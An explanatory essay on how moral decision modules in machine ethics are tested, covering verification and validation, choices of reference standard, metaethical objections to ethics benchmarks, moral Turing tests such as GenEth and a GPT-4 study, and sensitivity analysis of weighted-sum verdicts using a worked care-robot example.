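# Testing a machine ethics system: robustness, sensitivity analysis, cross-validation and measures of moral accuracy

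## What is being tested when a moral decision module is tested?

Machine ethics, a field shared by computer science and moral philosophy, tries to build machines whose behaviour takes moral considerations into account. These machines usually have an ordinary job, such as bringing an elderly patient her tablets, driving a car, or matching donated kidneys to people waiting for one. If such a system has a part that ranks or chooses options on moral grounds, that part is called its moral decision module. The module's verdict is the option or moral label it outputs for a case.

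A tester needs to know what they can change in a module and what they can observe, and both depend on its design. The module may add up weighted considerations, or it may be a statistical model fitted to people's choices or a language model prompted for a verdict.

### Three kinds of module

The weighted sum is the easiest kind of moral decision module to inspect. Someone lists the moral considerations that bear on a decision, scores every available option on each of them, and gives each consideration a weight for how much it counts against the others. The module takes the scores as input, uses the adjustable weights to compute a total for each option, and returns the option with the highest total as its verdict.

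Suppose a care robot's patient refuses medication. The robot can notify the doctor (option A) or accept the refusal (option B). The designers score both options from 0 to 1 on benefit to the patient, respect for her autonomy and avoidance of harm. All the numbers below are invented.

| Consideration | Weight | A: notify the doctor | B: accept the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
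| Autonomy | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Harm avoidance | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | 0.58 | 0.52 |

A's total is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.58, and the same sum for B gives 0.52, so the verdict is A. The margin, which is the best option's score minus the runner-up's, is 0.06. Compared with B, A gains 0.25 on benefit and 0.02 on harm avoidance but loses 0.21 on autonomy. The margin is small because A's large advantage on benefit is mostly offset by its large disadvantage on autonomy, so somewhat different weights might reverse the verdict.

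The invented case closely resembles one involving MedEthEx. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes this 2006 program, which advised health workers on ethical dilemmas. When a patient refused an antibiotic that could save their life, the program advised the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind, on the grounds that a patient who cannot foresee the consequences of refusing is not deciding with full autonomy. Its developers never tried the program on users in a working hospital. MedEthEx inferred how the duties relate from training cases, rather than relying purely on hand-set priorities. For each case, a biomedical ethicist supplied the right action and estimated how strongly every option satisfied or violated each duty.

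To build a fitted model, the designers collect a record of people's choices and use a fitting procedure to set the model's parameters so that its outputs reproduce the record as closely as possible. Given a description of a new case, the model then predicts what people would choose. For the care robot, the designers might give nurses descriptions of several hundred refusals and record whether each nurse would call the doctor. The resulting formula could even be a weighted sum, but its weights would come from the nurses' answers rather than being chosen directly.

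*Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), covers two well-known systems of this kind. Noothigattu and colleagues used data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about crashes involving driverless cars, to model each respondent's preferences, then combined these models into one model of the collective preference. Delphi, a much larger neural network, learned from a corpus of everyday moral judgements, and it answers questions typed in ordinary English, which puts it close to the third design.

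That design is a general-purpose language model that is asked a moral question. It replies in text, from which the tester has to extract a verdict. The tester can adjust little beyond the wording of the question, the choice of model and the settings that control how randomly it picks words. There are no scores to inspect, so there is no margin unless the tester finds a substitute for one. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* lists examples. Ahmad and Takemoto gave driving dilemmas to 52 language models, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven models more than 10,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

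### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, quote the standard definition of verification as establishing that a system "conforms to the specified requirements". Validation is establishing whether those requirements were the right ones. In the care-robot case, verification means checking that the software multiplies 0.3 by 0.9 and returns the option with the higher total. Validation means checking whether a robot in that bedroom ought to call the doctor. A module that passes verification can still fail validation by calling the doctor when it should not.

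Verification can use model checking or logical proof. A model checker takes a description of the system and checks whether a stated logical property holds in every execution the description allows. A logical proof derives the property from premises about the system, by hand or with a theorem prover. For the weighted sum, the property might be that the module never returns an option when another available option has a higher total. A programmer could prove that in a few lines, and the proof would still be valid if the weight on autonomy were zero.

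In a fuller example from their earlier work, Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that could step in when a person walked towards danger. A component called a governor ranked the robot's candidate tasks by Asimov's three laws, which come from science fiction and served only as a test code. The laws, in order of priority, are to avoid harming humans or letting them come to harm, to obey orders, and to protect oneself. Under a given law, either of two tasks may be preferable or neither, so comparing two tasks under three laws gives 27 combinations. The model checker searched the possibilities for two and for three tasks. It confirmed that whenever the governor chose a task that broke the law on self-protection, every alternative broke a higher law. No sample of trial runs could give a guarantee that strong, but as Dennis and Fisher say, it did not validate the ordering of the laws. *Practical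 Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports a similar result for ETHAN, an agent that ranks plans by the ethical principles they violate. ETHAN chose a plan that broke a principle only when all the other options were worse according to the policy its designers had written.

One might hope to close the gap by asking the people affected. If they can read the module's values and priorities and sign them off, perhaps the module is correct by construction. Dennis and Fisher answer with a smart home that would not evacuate. Its module applied the principle of double effect, a doctrine with roots in Catholic theology for actions that have both good and bad consequences. In their formal version, an action is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

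- the action itself does not have negative value;
- none of its intended consequences has negative value;
- at least one intended consequence has positive value;
- no negative consequence is the causal means to a positive one;
- the consequences add up to more than zero.

The designers gave "lights on" a value of −1, for the electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10. Now suppose there is a fire at night. People can leave only if they can see, and they can see only with the lights on. Evacuating with the lights on scores −1 + 10 = 9, which is comfortably positive. But the lights have negative value and are now a causal means to safety, so the condition on causal means rules the evacuation out. (The simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print also breaks the condition on intended consequences, because "lights on" is the intended result of switching on the lights. That rather supports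 their point about how easy such details are to miss.)

The code followed the doctrine as written. Each part looked sensible enough that a stakeholder would probably have approved it, and the designers had missed the implication. They could not at first agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that it no longer lies on the causal path to safety.

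Testers can expose this sort of fault with a concrete scenario for which someone has already decided the right answer. Dennis and Fisher did this for an unmanned aircraft that must make an emergency landing. The possible sites were a field with overhead power lines, a field with people in it, an empty public road and an empty field. They model-checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft would use the road only if no empty field was available. Model checking, a formal tool, served as validation here because the expected behaviour came from the designers' judgement about landings and could have contradicted the rules they had programmed.

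A recent project on an assistive care robot studied the two questions separately. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes interviews with four academic experts about whether the robot's rules were understandable, complete, correct and aligned with the ethical concerns of the setting. A quantitative evaluation then measured how effectively the software enforced those rules and how long enforcement took. Four academics, including computer scientists, are a small panel, and the software could enforce their approved rules very well even if nurses or patients would have asked for different ones.

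Another way to validate a moral decision module is the ethical Turing test. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a version in which an ethicist and the machine face the same dilemma, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) warns that the objections to Turing's original test also apply here. An obvious one is that a machine can match the ethicist's answers without having anything like the ethicist's reasons. The result can also depend on which ethicist is chosen, since experts disagree about hard cases.

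Verification is still necessary. Nallur discusses a robot whose designers encoded Asimov's laws as penalties of different sizes, and points out that a small change in the code, even a typing error that leaves the program valid, could completely reverse the robot's priorities. Formal verification would be a good way to catch such an error, but it can be slow. Nallur cites a report that verifying four properties of an unmanned aircraft took four days, which is too long if the rules have to change during a flight.

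How much there is to verify depends on the design. A weighted sum has an explicit specification. The closest thing a fitted model has to one is "agree with people's choices", which is checked statistically. Dennis and Fisher suspect that purely learned systems cannot currently be formally verified. With a language model, a tester can confirm that the reply names one of the two options, but there may be no written requirement to check the verdict against.

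### How often anyone evaluates

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, reviewed 49 papers describing 48 machines and sorted the evaluations by type. A "test" compares the machine's output with a ground truth taken from lay people, experts or the law. A "proof" uses a model checker or a logical argument to show that the machine meets its specification. An informal evaluation consists of a few example scenarios or a remark that the results look reasonable. Over half of the papers had only an informal evaluation or none. The rest were split about evenly between tests and proofs.

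Tolmeijer and colleagues note that proof assumes a correct and widely accepted specification already exists. Tests do not always supply the validation that proofs leave out. Their survey counts Vanderelst and Winfield's experiments with humanoid robots as a test against laws. These were Asimov's laws, which the robots had been programmed to follow, so the experiments were a form of verification. Much of what is called validation is also weak. Nallur found that many developers use a dilemma such as the runaway trolley as a stand-in for validation, and deem the implementation a success if the machine resolves it in a particular way. He found no generally accepted set of test cases.

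Five years after Tolmeijer's survey, Zhong and colleagues reported that nearly 50% of the papers they examined on top-down systems, which start from stated principles, contained no evaluation. They suspect that many of the proposed systems were never complete enough to run. The two surveys chose their papers differently, and Zhong and colleagues did not aim to be exhaustive, so the figures cannot show whether evaluation practices have improved.

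Most papers on systems that learn from data included an evaluation. This is easy to do because developers can train a model on part of a data set of human judgements and score it against the rest. But the results are less reassuring than they sound, because a model built from popular opinion is also scored against popular opinion.

*Beyond Verdicts* surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and finds that the vast majority rely on pre-packaged scenarios in which the morally relevant features already stand out. It also finds too much emphasis on the accuracy of verdicts. In the care-robot case, a pre-packaged scenario would tell the model that the patient is refusing her medicine and that her autonomy is at stake. A real robot might have to infer this from only a full pill cup and a patient who changes the subject.

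### Sensitivity and robustness

A tester can change something and see whether the verdict changes, even when nobody can say which verdict is right. Sensitivity is how much an output changes when a weight or an input changes, and sensitivity analysis measures it. In a weighted sum, the tester can calculate the effect of changing an input directly from its weight. Lowering A's benefit score by 0.1 lowers its total by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is most of the margin. The same reduction in A's score for harm avoidance lowers the total by only 0.02. Fitted models and language models rarely allow such a direct calculation, so the tester has to change the case and run it again.

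A change in the total doesn't always change the verdict. If A's benefit score falls from 0.8 to 0.7, its total drops to 0.53 and the verdict is still A. If the score falls to 0.6, the total drops to 0.48 and the verdict becomes B. A tester who records only verdicts will miss the first drop and may mistake the second for a sudden jump.

Robustness means keeping the same verdict under changes that ought not to alter it, such as a different surname for the patient or a different order in which the robot's software lists the two options. A good module must also respond to changes that should alter the verdict. If the refused item is a vitamin tablet, the benefit of notifying the doctor is 0.2 instead of 0.8, so A's total falls to 0.28 and the verdict switches to B, as it should. A module that returned A in every case would be perfectly robust, but it would still call the doctor when a patient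 declined a vitamin tablet.

In the MedEthEx case, by contrast, the score should change. If the patient is confused and her refusal is less than fully autonomous, the designers might lower B's autonomy score from 0.9 to 0.5. B's total then drops to 0.40, and the margin in favour of calling the doctor triples to 0.18. The verdict stays the same, but the module has responded to a morally relevant fact, which it could do only because someone adjusted the score for her confusion. If the robot cannot detect confusion, the total will not change, and a tester who looks only for unwanted changes will find nothing wrong.

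So the tester has to decide in advance which changes should affect the verdict, and that is itself a moral decision. It is easy for the smart home's module, which was sensitive to nightfall, because nobody thinks nightfall is a reason to leave people in a burning house. It is harder for the patient's age. One tester may hold that a competent refusal deserves the same respect at 30 and at 85, and count any change of verdict as a failure of robustness. Another may think that age alters what the medicine can achieve, and count the same change as correct behaviour.

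## By what standard can a moral verdict be marked right or wrong?

The two testers who disagree about the patient's age would mark the same module differently, because each would compare its verdicts with a different set of answers. Those answers, or the principles that generate them, are the reference standard. Tolmeijer and colleagues contrast moral machines with thermostats. Anyone with a thermometer can check whether a thermostat turned on the heating when the room got cold, but people disagree about which moral verdicts are correct and who should supply the answers.

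### Whose answers?

An obvious standard is the judgement of expert ethicists. If the care robot's verdicts match theirs, the module reproduces informed judgement, at least on the cases in the test. But ethicists are deeply divided on some basic questions, and Tolmeijer and colleagues add that ethicists' expertise is open to challenge. They recommend building test sets from typical cases in one domain, with answers that experts in that domain agree on. For the care robot, these experts might be geriatric nurses. Such a test set is more stable, but it leaves out every case on which the nurses disagree, so a high score doesn't show how well the robot handles those cases.

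Agreement with the general public shows that most people would find the module's verdicts normal, which matters for a machine they have to live with. This standard can fail because moral opinion varies across cultures and can be evenly divided within a single country, as it is on abortion in the United States. Even near-unanimous opinion can be wrong. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that slavery was widely accepted in much of the world until about 150 years ago.

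A tester who wants the public's answer also has to decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them. Combining them is harder than it looks. Suppose three people agree that the robot should accept a refusal only if the patient understands what she is refusing and missing the dose is harmless. They assess one case as follows:

| | Does she understand? | Is missing the dose harmless? | Accept the refusal? |
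|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion. A tester who polls people on the conditions will mark "accept" as correct, while one who polls them on the verdict will mark it wrong. *Beyond Verdicts* uses this kind of result, well known in the theory of collective choice, to argue that a cohort's judgements do not straightforwardly add up to a ground truth.

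One could instead ask only the people affected by the decision, such as the patient, her family and the nurses. Their agreement would show that the people who bear the consequences can accept the verdicts, which an online panel of strangers cannot show. But the interests of affected people conflict. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) discusses a driverless car that must either hit five pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger. Even if swerving is right, customers may prefer a car that always protects its passenger. The manufacturer has a commercial reason to treat their preference as the ethical one, even though the pedestrians are also affected.

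Laws and professional codes have the advantage that someone with authority has written them down. A module whose verdicts match them is compliant. Tolmeijer and colleagues think this works best where the rules are specific to a domain, as with the laws of armed conflict or an engineers' code of ethics. Most everyday conduct falls outside the law. Lying is legal in most contexts, so a care robot could repeatedly deceive its patient and still score perfectly. Laws can also be unjust, as those that permitted slavery were.

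The last candidate is a stated moral theory. Agreement with it shows that the module applies the theory faithfully, but the same verdict may be wrong under another theory. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pushes a heavy person off a footbridge into its path. Many utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, would mark pushing as correct, while Kantians would mark it as wrong because it uses a person merely as a means. A theory may also leave a lot for the tester to decide. A utilitarian tester, for example, must choose a measure of well-being, and different measures can lead to different verdicts. Applying a theory faithfully can also be disastrous, as it was in the smart home.

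### Does marking a verdict presuppose moral facts?

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that it is impossible to benchmark how ethical a system is, whichever standard the tester picks. A benchmark is a data set combined with a metric. In their main example, the Moral Machine survey on self-driving cars, the data are respondents' choices and the metric is closeness to the average choice. They object that these data describe what people say they would choose, so concluding that a car ought to do the same derives an "ought" from an "is". The score also measures agreement with a particular group of people, which is only a proxy for being right.

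Their central argument comes from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and whether they can be true. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A benchmark needs a ground truth with which to compare a system's outputs.
2. In ethics, a ground truth requires moral facts that hold whatever anyone's views or conventions are, and we must be able to know those facts.
3. Philosophers dispute whether there are any such facts. Moral realists believe that there are. Emotivists think that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and so cannot be true or false, and error theorists think that all such claims are false.
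4. Researchers who benchmark ethics therefore take a contested claim for granted, and if moral realism is false, what they are trying to do is impossible.

The second step is the weak one. Marking a test requires an answer key, but the key can record conventions. English spelling is entirely conventional, and a spelling checker can still be benchmarked. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves list, among the alternatives to realism, the view that morality is a function of social conventions. If that view is correct, a good survey of a society's conventions is direct evidence about the ground truth.

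The other alternatives leave less to measure. An emotivist could still check whether the care robot's verdicts fit the attitudes of its patients. Error theory is the harshest case, because no answer key of moral claims could be true, but an error theorist could still mark whether each verdict follows from the hospital's policy. So if moral realism is false, verdicts can still be benchmarked, but no score measures moral truth of the realist's kind. This would undercut a claim that one model is "more ethical" than another if the claim means more than agreement with some chosen standard.

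The requirement that we can know the moral facts seems to be the stronger part of the argument. A realist who cannot tell which answers are correct has to rely on ethicists, surveys and statutes like everyone else.

The objection about "is" and "ought" holds against anyone who infers "the car ought to swerve" directly from "most respondents would swerve". A tester can repair the inference by adding a premise, for instance that cars on public roads ought to follow the considered view of the majority. The disagreement is then about that premise, which the example of slavery gives us reason to doubt.

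LaCroix and Luccioni also think that moral dilemmas make bad test questions, because philosophers design them to have no right answer. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a discussion of abortion, to examine the moral issue without the feelings that abortion arouses. LaCroix and Luccioni are right that such a case was never meant as a test question. But it would be more accurate to say that dilemmas have no agreed answer, since a utilitarian may think the answer is obvious. Plenty of useful test cases are also not dilemmas, such as the burning house, where everyone agrees on the answer.

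Finally, LaCroix and Luccioni argue that even if moral realism is true, benchmarking fails because of the long tail, the practically endless supply of rare situations that no data set covers. This is a serious problem, but it affects every benchmark. A pedestrian detector will also encounter pedestrians unlike any in its test set, and engineers conclude that its score applies to a limited range of cases, not that it is meaningless. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the stakes are different, because a chess program that mishandles an unfamiliar position only loses a game. That is a good reason to be careful about deploying a moral decision module, but it doesn't make the benchmark incoherent.

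### Declared standards and ordinary cases

A tester can avoid most of this by stating the standard and claiming only that the system conforms to it. Suppose the tester reports that the care robot's verdict matched the hospital's written policy in 94 of 100 refusals. An error theorist and a Kantian could both check that figure and accept it. LaCroix and Luccioni come close to accepting this approach when they propose that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, and state which set of values a model aligns with and in what context.

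Testing a system against a declared policy is a form of verification, with the policy as the specification, so someone still has to defend the policy separately. Any report of the score also has to name the policy, because "94% agreement with the refusals policy of one hospital" easily turns into "94% moral accuracy" in a brochure.

Tolmeijer and colleagues accept that the existence of objective moral values is controversial, but think this matters less in practice than it seems to, because real dilemmas are rare and experts and lay people largely agree in many domains on what is acceptable. If designers keep machines to mundane settings, deep disagreements will seldom come up. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, go further, arguing that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree.

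This is persuasive for most of what a care robot does in a day. Nobody needs a theory of moral truth to mark it wrong for hiding a patient's glasses. The argument helps much less with kidney allocation, which requires choosing between people with competing claims. The boundary between mundane and contested cases is also hard to draw, since an act as ordinary as switching on a light can start a house fire. Nor can a machine avoid the problem by declining to decide. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that not acting is also a moral choice, and that keeping driverless cars off the road until everyone agrees would allow accidents the cars could prevent.

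### Comparing a module with human judges

Another approach is to let people compare the machine's moral judgements with human ones. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test. Judges read moral discourse from a human and a machine, and the machine passes if they cannot tell which is which. A machine could fail this test by giving noticeably better answers than the human, so they suggested a comparative version, in which judges pick the more moral set of responses and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

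Anderson and Anderson say this proposal inspired their ethical Turing test, in which the machine has to match ethicists' answers. They used the test on GenEth, a program that infers a principle from cases that ethicists have already decided. GenEth scores each action by how far the action satisfies or violates each duty, and describes a case by subtracting the worse action's scores from the better action's.

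Two of its cases concern whether a car should take control from its driver. Each action is scored on the duties to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy, in that order. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers leaving the driver alone, so subtracting the rejected action's scores from the preferred action's gives (0, 0, 2). In the second case, the driver is weaving in and out of the lane for no visible reason. The ethicist prefers taking control, and the difference is (0, 2, −2).

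GenEth starts with a principle under which every action is preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle no longer ranks any action the ethicist rejected above the approved one, and it adds alternative conditions where one set cannot cover all the approved choices. After these two cases, an action is preferable if the difference on staying in lane is at least 1, or if the differences on staying in lane and on autonomy are both at least −1. The first case meets the condition on both duties, and the second meets the condition on staying in lane alone. If the preferred and rejected actions swap places, the differences become (0, 0, −2) and (0, −2, 2), and neither condition holds.

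In the test of GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 questions about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) agreed with GenEth. All five ethicists agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with GenEth every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85%. About 60% of the questions were training cases, which the program fits by design, so on those the panel was testing whether other ethicists shared the answers GenEth had been given. Because GenEth's answer matched the majority's on every question, no other set of answers could have scored higher with this panel. The 12% disagreement in the full panel consists entirely of ethicists differing from their own majority, which would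 limit any system's score.

The ethicists disagreed most in the domain of reconsidering treatment, which covers the MedEthEx question of whether to try again to change a patient's mind. They agreed more clearly in the other three domains, which gives some support to the view that people converge on ordinary cases. Anderson and Anderson believe they could improve the result by rewording the questions to point more clearly to the ethical features involved. That might well raise agreement, but by giving the ethicists more of the analysis in advance.

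In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both the original test and the comparative one on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They collected explanations of why ten acts were or were not wrong. Five were moral transgressions, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Raters selected the best human explanations from those of 68 undergraduates, while GPT-4's explanations were its first replies to each prompt. A final sample of 286 adults in the United States first compared the ten pairs of human and GPT-4 explanations on ten qualities, without knowing that a machine was involved.

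GPT-4 passed the comparative test. The judges rated its explanations as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair than the human ones, and agreed with them more. Their ratings did not differ significantly on compassion, emotion or bias. The preference for GPT-4 was reliable, but on some qualities it was small. Each judge's score for a quality could range from 10 in favour of the human to 10 in favour of GPT-4, and the median for virtue was 1 in favour of GPT-4. The typical judge therefore chose GPT-4 as more virtuous in only one more pair than they chose the human.

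Then Aharoni and colleagues told the judges that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, and asked them which one. Between 58% and 82% identified it correctly, depending on the pair, and on nine of the ten pairs this was significantly better than guessing, so GPT-4 failed the original test. Word choice and length were each mentioned as a difference by about 70% of the judges. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the human ones 324.

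Neither outcome shows whether GPT-4's verdicts were right. In the robbery pair, both passages call the act wrong, so a judge who prefers one of them is choosing between explanations of the same verdict. Where verdicts differ, judges could prefer a bad one because it is defended more fluently. They may also respond to cues unrelated to morality. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes how displays of confidence and emotion lead people to see a language model as more human-like, especially when it gives moral advice. Being indistinguishable from a person is no better as evidence that a machine's verdicts are right. In a slave-owning society, a machine that copied the prevailing prejudices would have been hard to tell apart from most people, and the judges would have shared those prejudices.

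### What evaluations of language models have measured

*Beyond Verdicts* tallies its 69 papers by data set, by the behaviours they elicited from the models, and by the metrics they applied. A paper can appear in several rows.

| Aspect | What the papers did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets | Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| | Used artificial dilemmas | 37 |
| | Used staged everyday scenarios | 24 |
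| | Used cases found in real-world sources | 14 |
| Behaviours | Asked for a verdict | 68 |
| | Asked for a justification | 33 |
| | Tested whether users can steer the model towards a different moral outlook | 13 |
| | Tested whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 |
| Metrics | Compared verdicts with a reference standard | 52 |
| | Measured consistency across similar cases or repeated queries | 28 |
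| | Assessed the quality of reasoning | 27 |
| | Checked whether verdicts fell within reasonable bounds | 10 |
| | Ran some form of moral Turing test | 7 |

The data sets range from eight medical vignettes to more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem, material that LaCroix and Luccioni consider unfit for marking. Fixed sets have another drawback: the published cases may be in a newer model's training data. When cases were based on a theory, it almost always came from Western philosophy or psychology. The reference standards ranged from crowd-workers' labels to expert judgements, so two papers that both report "accuracy" may be measuring agreement with very different people.

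Nearly half the papers required justifications, but none examined whether the stated reasons produced the verdict. For the care robot, that would mean checking whether a module that cites the patient's autonomy would decide differently if she were confused.

*Beyond Verdicts* proposes judging a model by whether it is reasonable, and using ground truth only in extreme cases. A reasonable model keeps its verdicts within an acceptable range, can give adequate reasons for them, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. (The survey counts ten papers that checked for an acceptable range, although its discussion calls this question untouched.) The proposal suits cases like the refused medication, where notifying the doctor and accepting the refusal might both be acceptable, but crushing the tablet into the patient's soup would not.

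An acceptable range of verdicts is still a reference standard, though a more tolerant one, and someone has to decide where the range ends. In a slave-owning society, a panel defining the range of reasonable opinion might well have included the view that slavery is acceptable. Requiring the module to treat similar cases alike would not have corrected that mistake, because a module can be consistently wrong.

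## Does the verdict survive a change in the weights?

The care robot's designers gave benefit a weight of 0.5, autonomy 0.3 and harm avoidance 0.2. They could probably defend the order of those weights, and perhaps counting benefit for about half. But nobody could say why the weight on benefit should be 0.50 and not 0.42. If a weight of 0.42 would have stopped the robot from calling the doctor, the patient's treatment depends on someone's preference for round numbers.

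A tester can find out by changing the weights and keeping the scores fixed. This works on any module that has a weight for each moral consideration, whether the designers chose the weights or fitted them to people's choices. It doesn't work on a language model because no single one of its billions of internal parameters, which engineers also call weights, stands for a moral consideration such as autonomy.

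### How far can one weight move?

Notifying the doctor (option A) scores 0.5 higher than accepting the refusal (option B) on benefit, 0.1 higher on harm avoidance, and 0.7 lower on autonomy. Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results gives A's 0.06 lead.

The weights have to add up to 1, so the tester can't change one of them alone. A simple solution is to let the other two share what is left in their original ratio, here 3:2. If w is the weight on benefit, autonomy gets 0.6(1 − w) and harm avoidance gets 0.4(1 − w), so:

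A's lead = 0.5w − 0.7 × 0.6(1 − w) + 0.1 × 0.4(1 − w) = 0.88w − 0.38

The lead is zero when w = 0.38/0.88, or about 0.43. Above this break-even weight the verdict is A, and below it the verdict is B.

Triantaphyllou and Sánchez (1997), in *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Some Deterministic Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods*, set out a method for measuring sensitivity both to the weights and to the options' scores. More recently, O'Shea, Deeney and colleagues (2026), in *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis using the weighted sum model*, found a way to calculate exactly how far each weight can move before the ranking changes, with no need for simulation or trial and error. With only two options, the algebra above is enough. Repeating it for the other two weights gives:

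| Consideration | Weight | Verdict stays A while the weight is | Change needed to flip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.5 | above 0.432 | −0.068 (−14%) |
| Autonomy | 0.3 | below 0.355 | +0.055 (+18%) |
| Harm avoidance | 0.2 | anywhere from 0 to 1 | none is enough |

BPMSG's *Sensitivity Analysis in AHP*, an online guide to a popular technique for setting weights, defines the most critical criterion as the one whose weight needs the smallest change to swap the ranking of two options. In the care robot's case, this is autonomy if the tester measures the change in absolute terms and benefit if they measure it as a percentage. Either answer is defensible, so a tester who reports the most critical criterion also has to say which measure they used.

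Suppose the tester decides in advance to call the verdict robust if it stays the same when any weight changes by 10%. A 10% cut lowers the weight on benefit to 0.45, and A still leads by 0.016, so the module passes. If the tester had chosen 15%, the weight would fall to 0.425, B would lead by 0.006, and the module would fail.

Even "15%" is ambiguous. The tester could cut the weight on benefit first and then rescale all three weights so that they add up to 1. The cut gives 0.425 as before, but the weights then sum to 0.925, and rescaling raises the weight on benefit to 0.46. That is above break-even, so the same module passes a test that can also be described as a 15% cut.

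The tester also need not keep the other weights in the ratio 3:2. If everything that benefit loses goes to autonomy, the two options tie when the weight on benefit falls to 0.45. If it all goes to harm avoidance, they don't tie until the weight on benefit falls to 0.35. Mareschal and Wolters (1995) avoid choosing a direction by looking for the smallest change in the weights that would put another option first. For the care robot, if the size of a change is the amount of weight moved, the smallest is a transfer of 0.05 from benefit to autonomy.

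### Changing several weights at once

Two changes in the weights can reverse the verdict together even if neither does so alone. Suppose A leads by 0.06. Cutting the weight on benefit from 0.5 to 0.425 reduces that lead by 0.0375, and raising the weight on autonomy from 0.3 to 0.345 reduces it by 0.0315. Either change alone leaves A ahead, but together they reduce its lead by 0.069, which puts the other option ahead. These figures omit rescaling, which divides both options' totals by the same number and so can't change which is ahead.

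Statisticians have complained for years about testers who change one factor at a time. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, give a geometric proof that the practice is inefficient. The possible values of two factors can be drawn as a square, with the current values at its centre. Changing one factor at a time tests only points on a cross through the centre, and the cross fits inside the largest circle that the square can hold. That circle covers 79% of the square, and the corners outside it, where both factors are extreme, are never tested. With three factors, the equivalent is a ball that fills 52% of a cube. With ten, the equivalent of the ball fills only 0.25% of the space, so Saltelli (2016) claims that a typical one-at-a-time analysis of ten factors leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored, which he calls "total blindness".

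That criticism is too harsh on a plain weighted sum. Before rescaling, the effects of separate weight changes add up, as 0.0375 and 0.0315 did, so a tester who knows them can calculate the results at the corners without testing them. The criticism applies fully to a fitted model in which considerations interact, for instance one where autonomy counts for more when the medicine does little good.

### Sampling all the possible weights

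*Simulation Techniques for the Sensitivity Analysis of Multicriteria Decision-Models* (Butler and colleagues, 1997) changes all the weights at once and analyses the results statistically. In the simplest version of this method, a program draws a random set of weights that add up to 1, works out the verdict, and repeats this thousands of times. The tester then reports how often each option won. With 10,000 draws, each option's share of wins will usually be within one percentage point of the true figure.

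With only three weights, we can calculate exactly how often A wins. The possible sets of weights form a triangle, with each corner giving all the weight to benefit, autonomy or harm avoidance. A's lead over B changes linearly across the triangle, so the ties form a straight line, which cuts off the autonomy corner, where B wins. Measured from that corner, the line crosses the edge to benefit 7/12 of the way along and the edge to harm avoidance 7/8 of the way along. B therefore wins in 7/12 × 7/8 = 49/96 of the triangle's area, or 51%. If the weights are drawn uniformly from all possible sets, A wins only 49% of the time.

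The draws have to be uniform over the triangle. The obvious shortcut of drawing three numbers between 0 and 1 and dividing each by their sum produces too many sets of weights near the middle of the triangle and too few near the corners, and A's share comes out at 43%. A fixed grid avoids this problem but grows quickly. In steps of 0.1, there are 66 ways to divide the weight among three considerations and 92,378 ways to divide it among ten. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (Williams and Cai, 2024) compares several ways of choosing sets of weights, taking this growth into account and aiming to avoid testing effectively the same set twice.

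A tester who has some idea of what the weights should be can sample from a smaller region. The care robot's verdict looks very different depending on the region:

| Weights allowed, always adding up to 1 | Share of them for which A wins |
|---|---|
| Each within 10% of the designers' value | 100% |
| Each within 15% of the designers' value | 99% |
| Each within 0.1 of the designers' value | 83% |
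| Any, provided benefit outweighs autonomy and autonomy outweighs harm avoidance | 78% |
| Any at all | 49% |

The second row is for the test that the module failed. The verdict flips at the edge of the 15% range, but only for about one set of weights in 140. Testers could therefore correctly call the module sensitive to the weights or robust, depending on whether they care about the worst case or the typical case.

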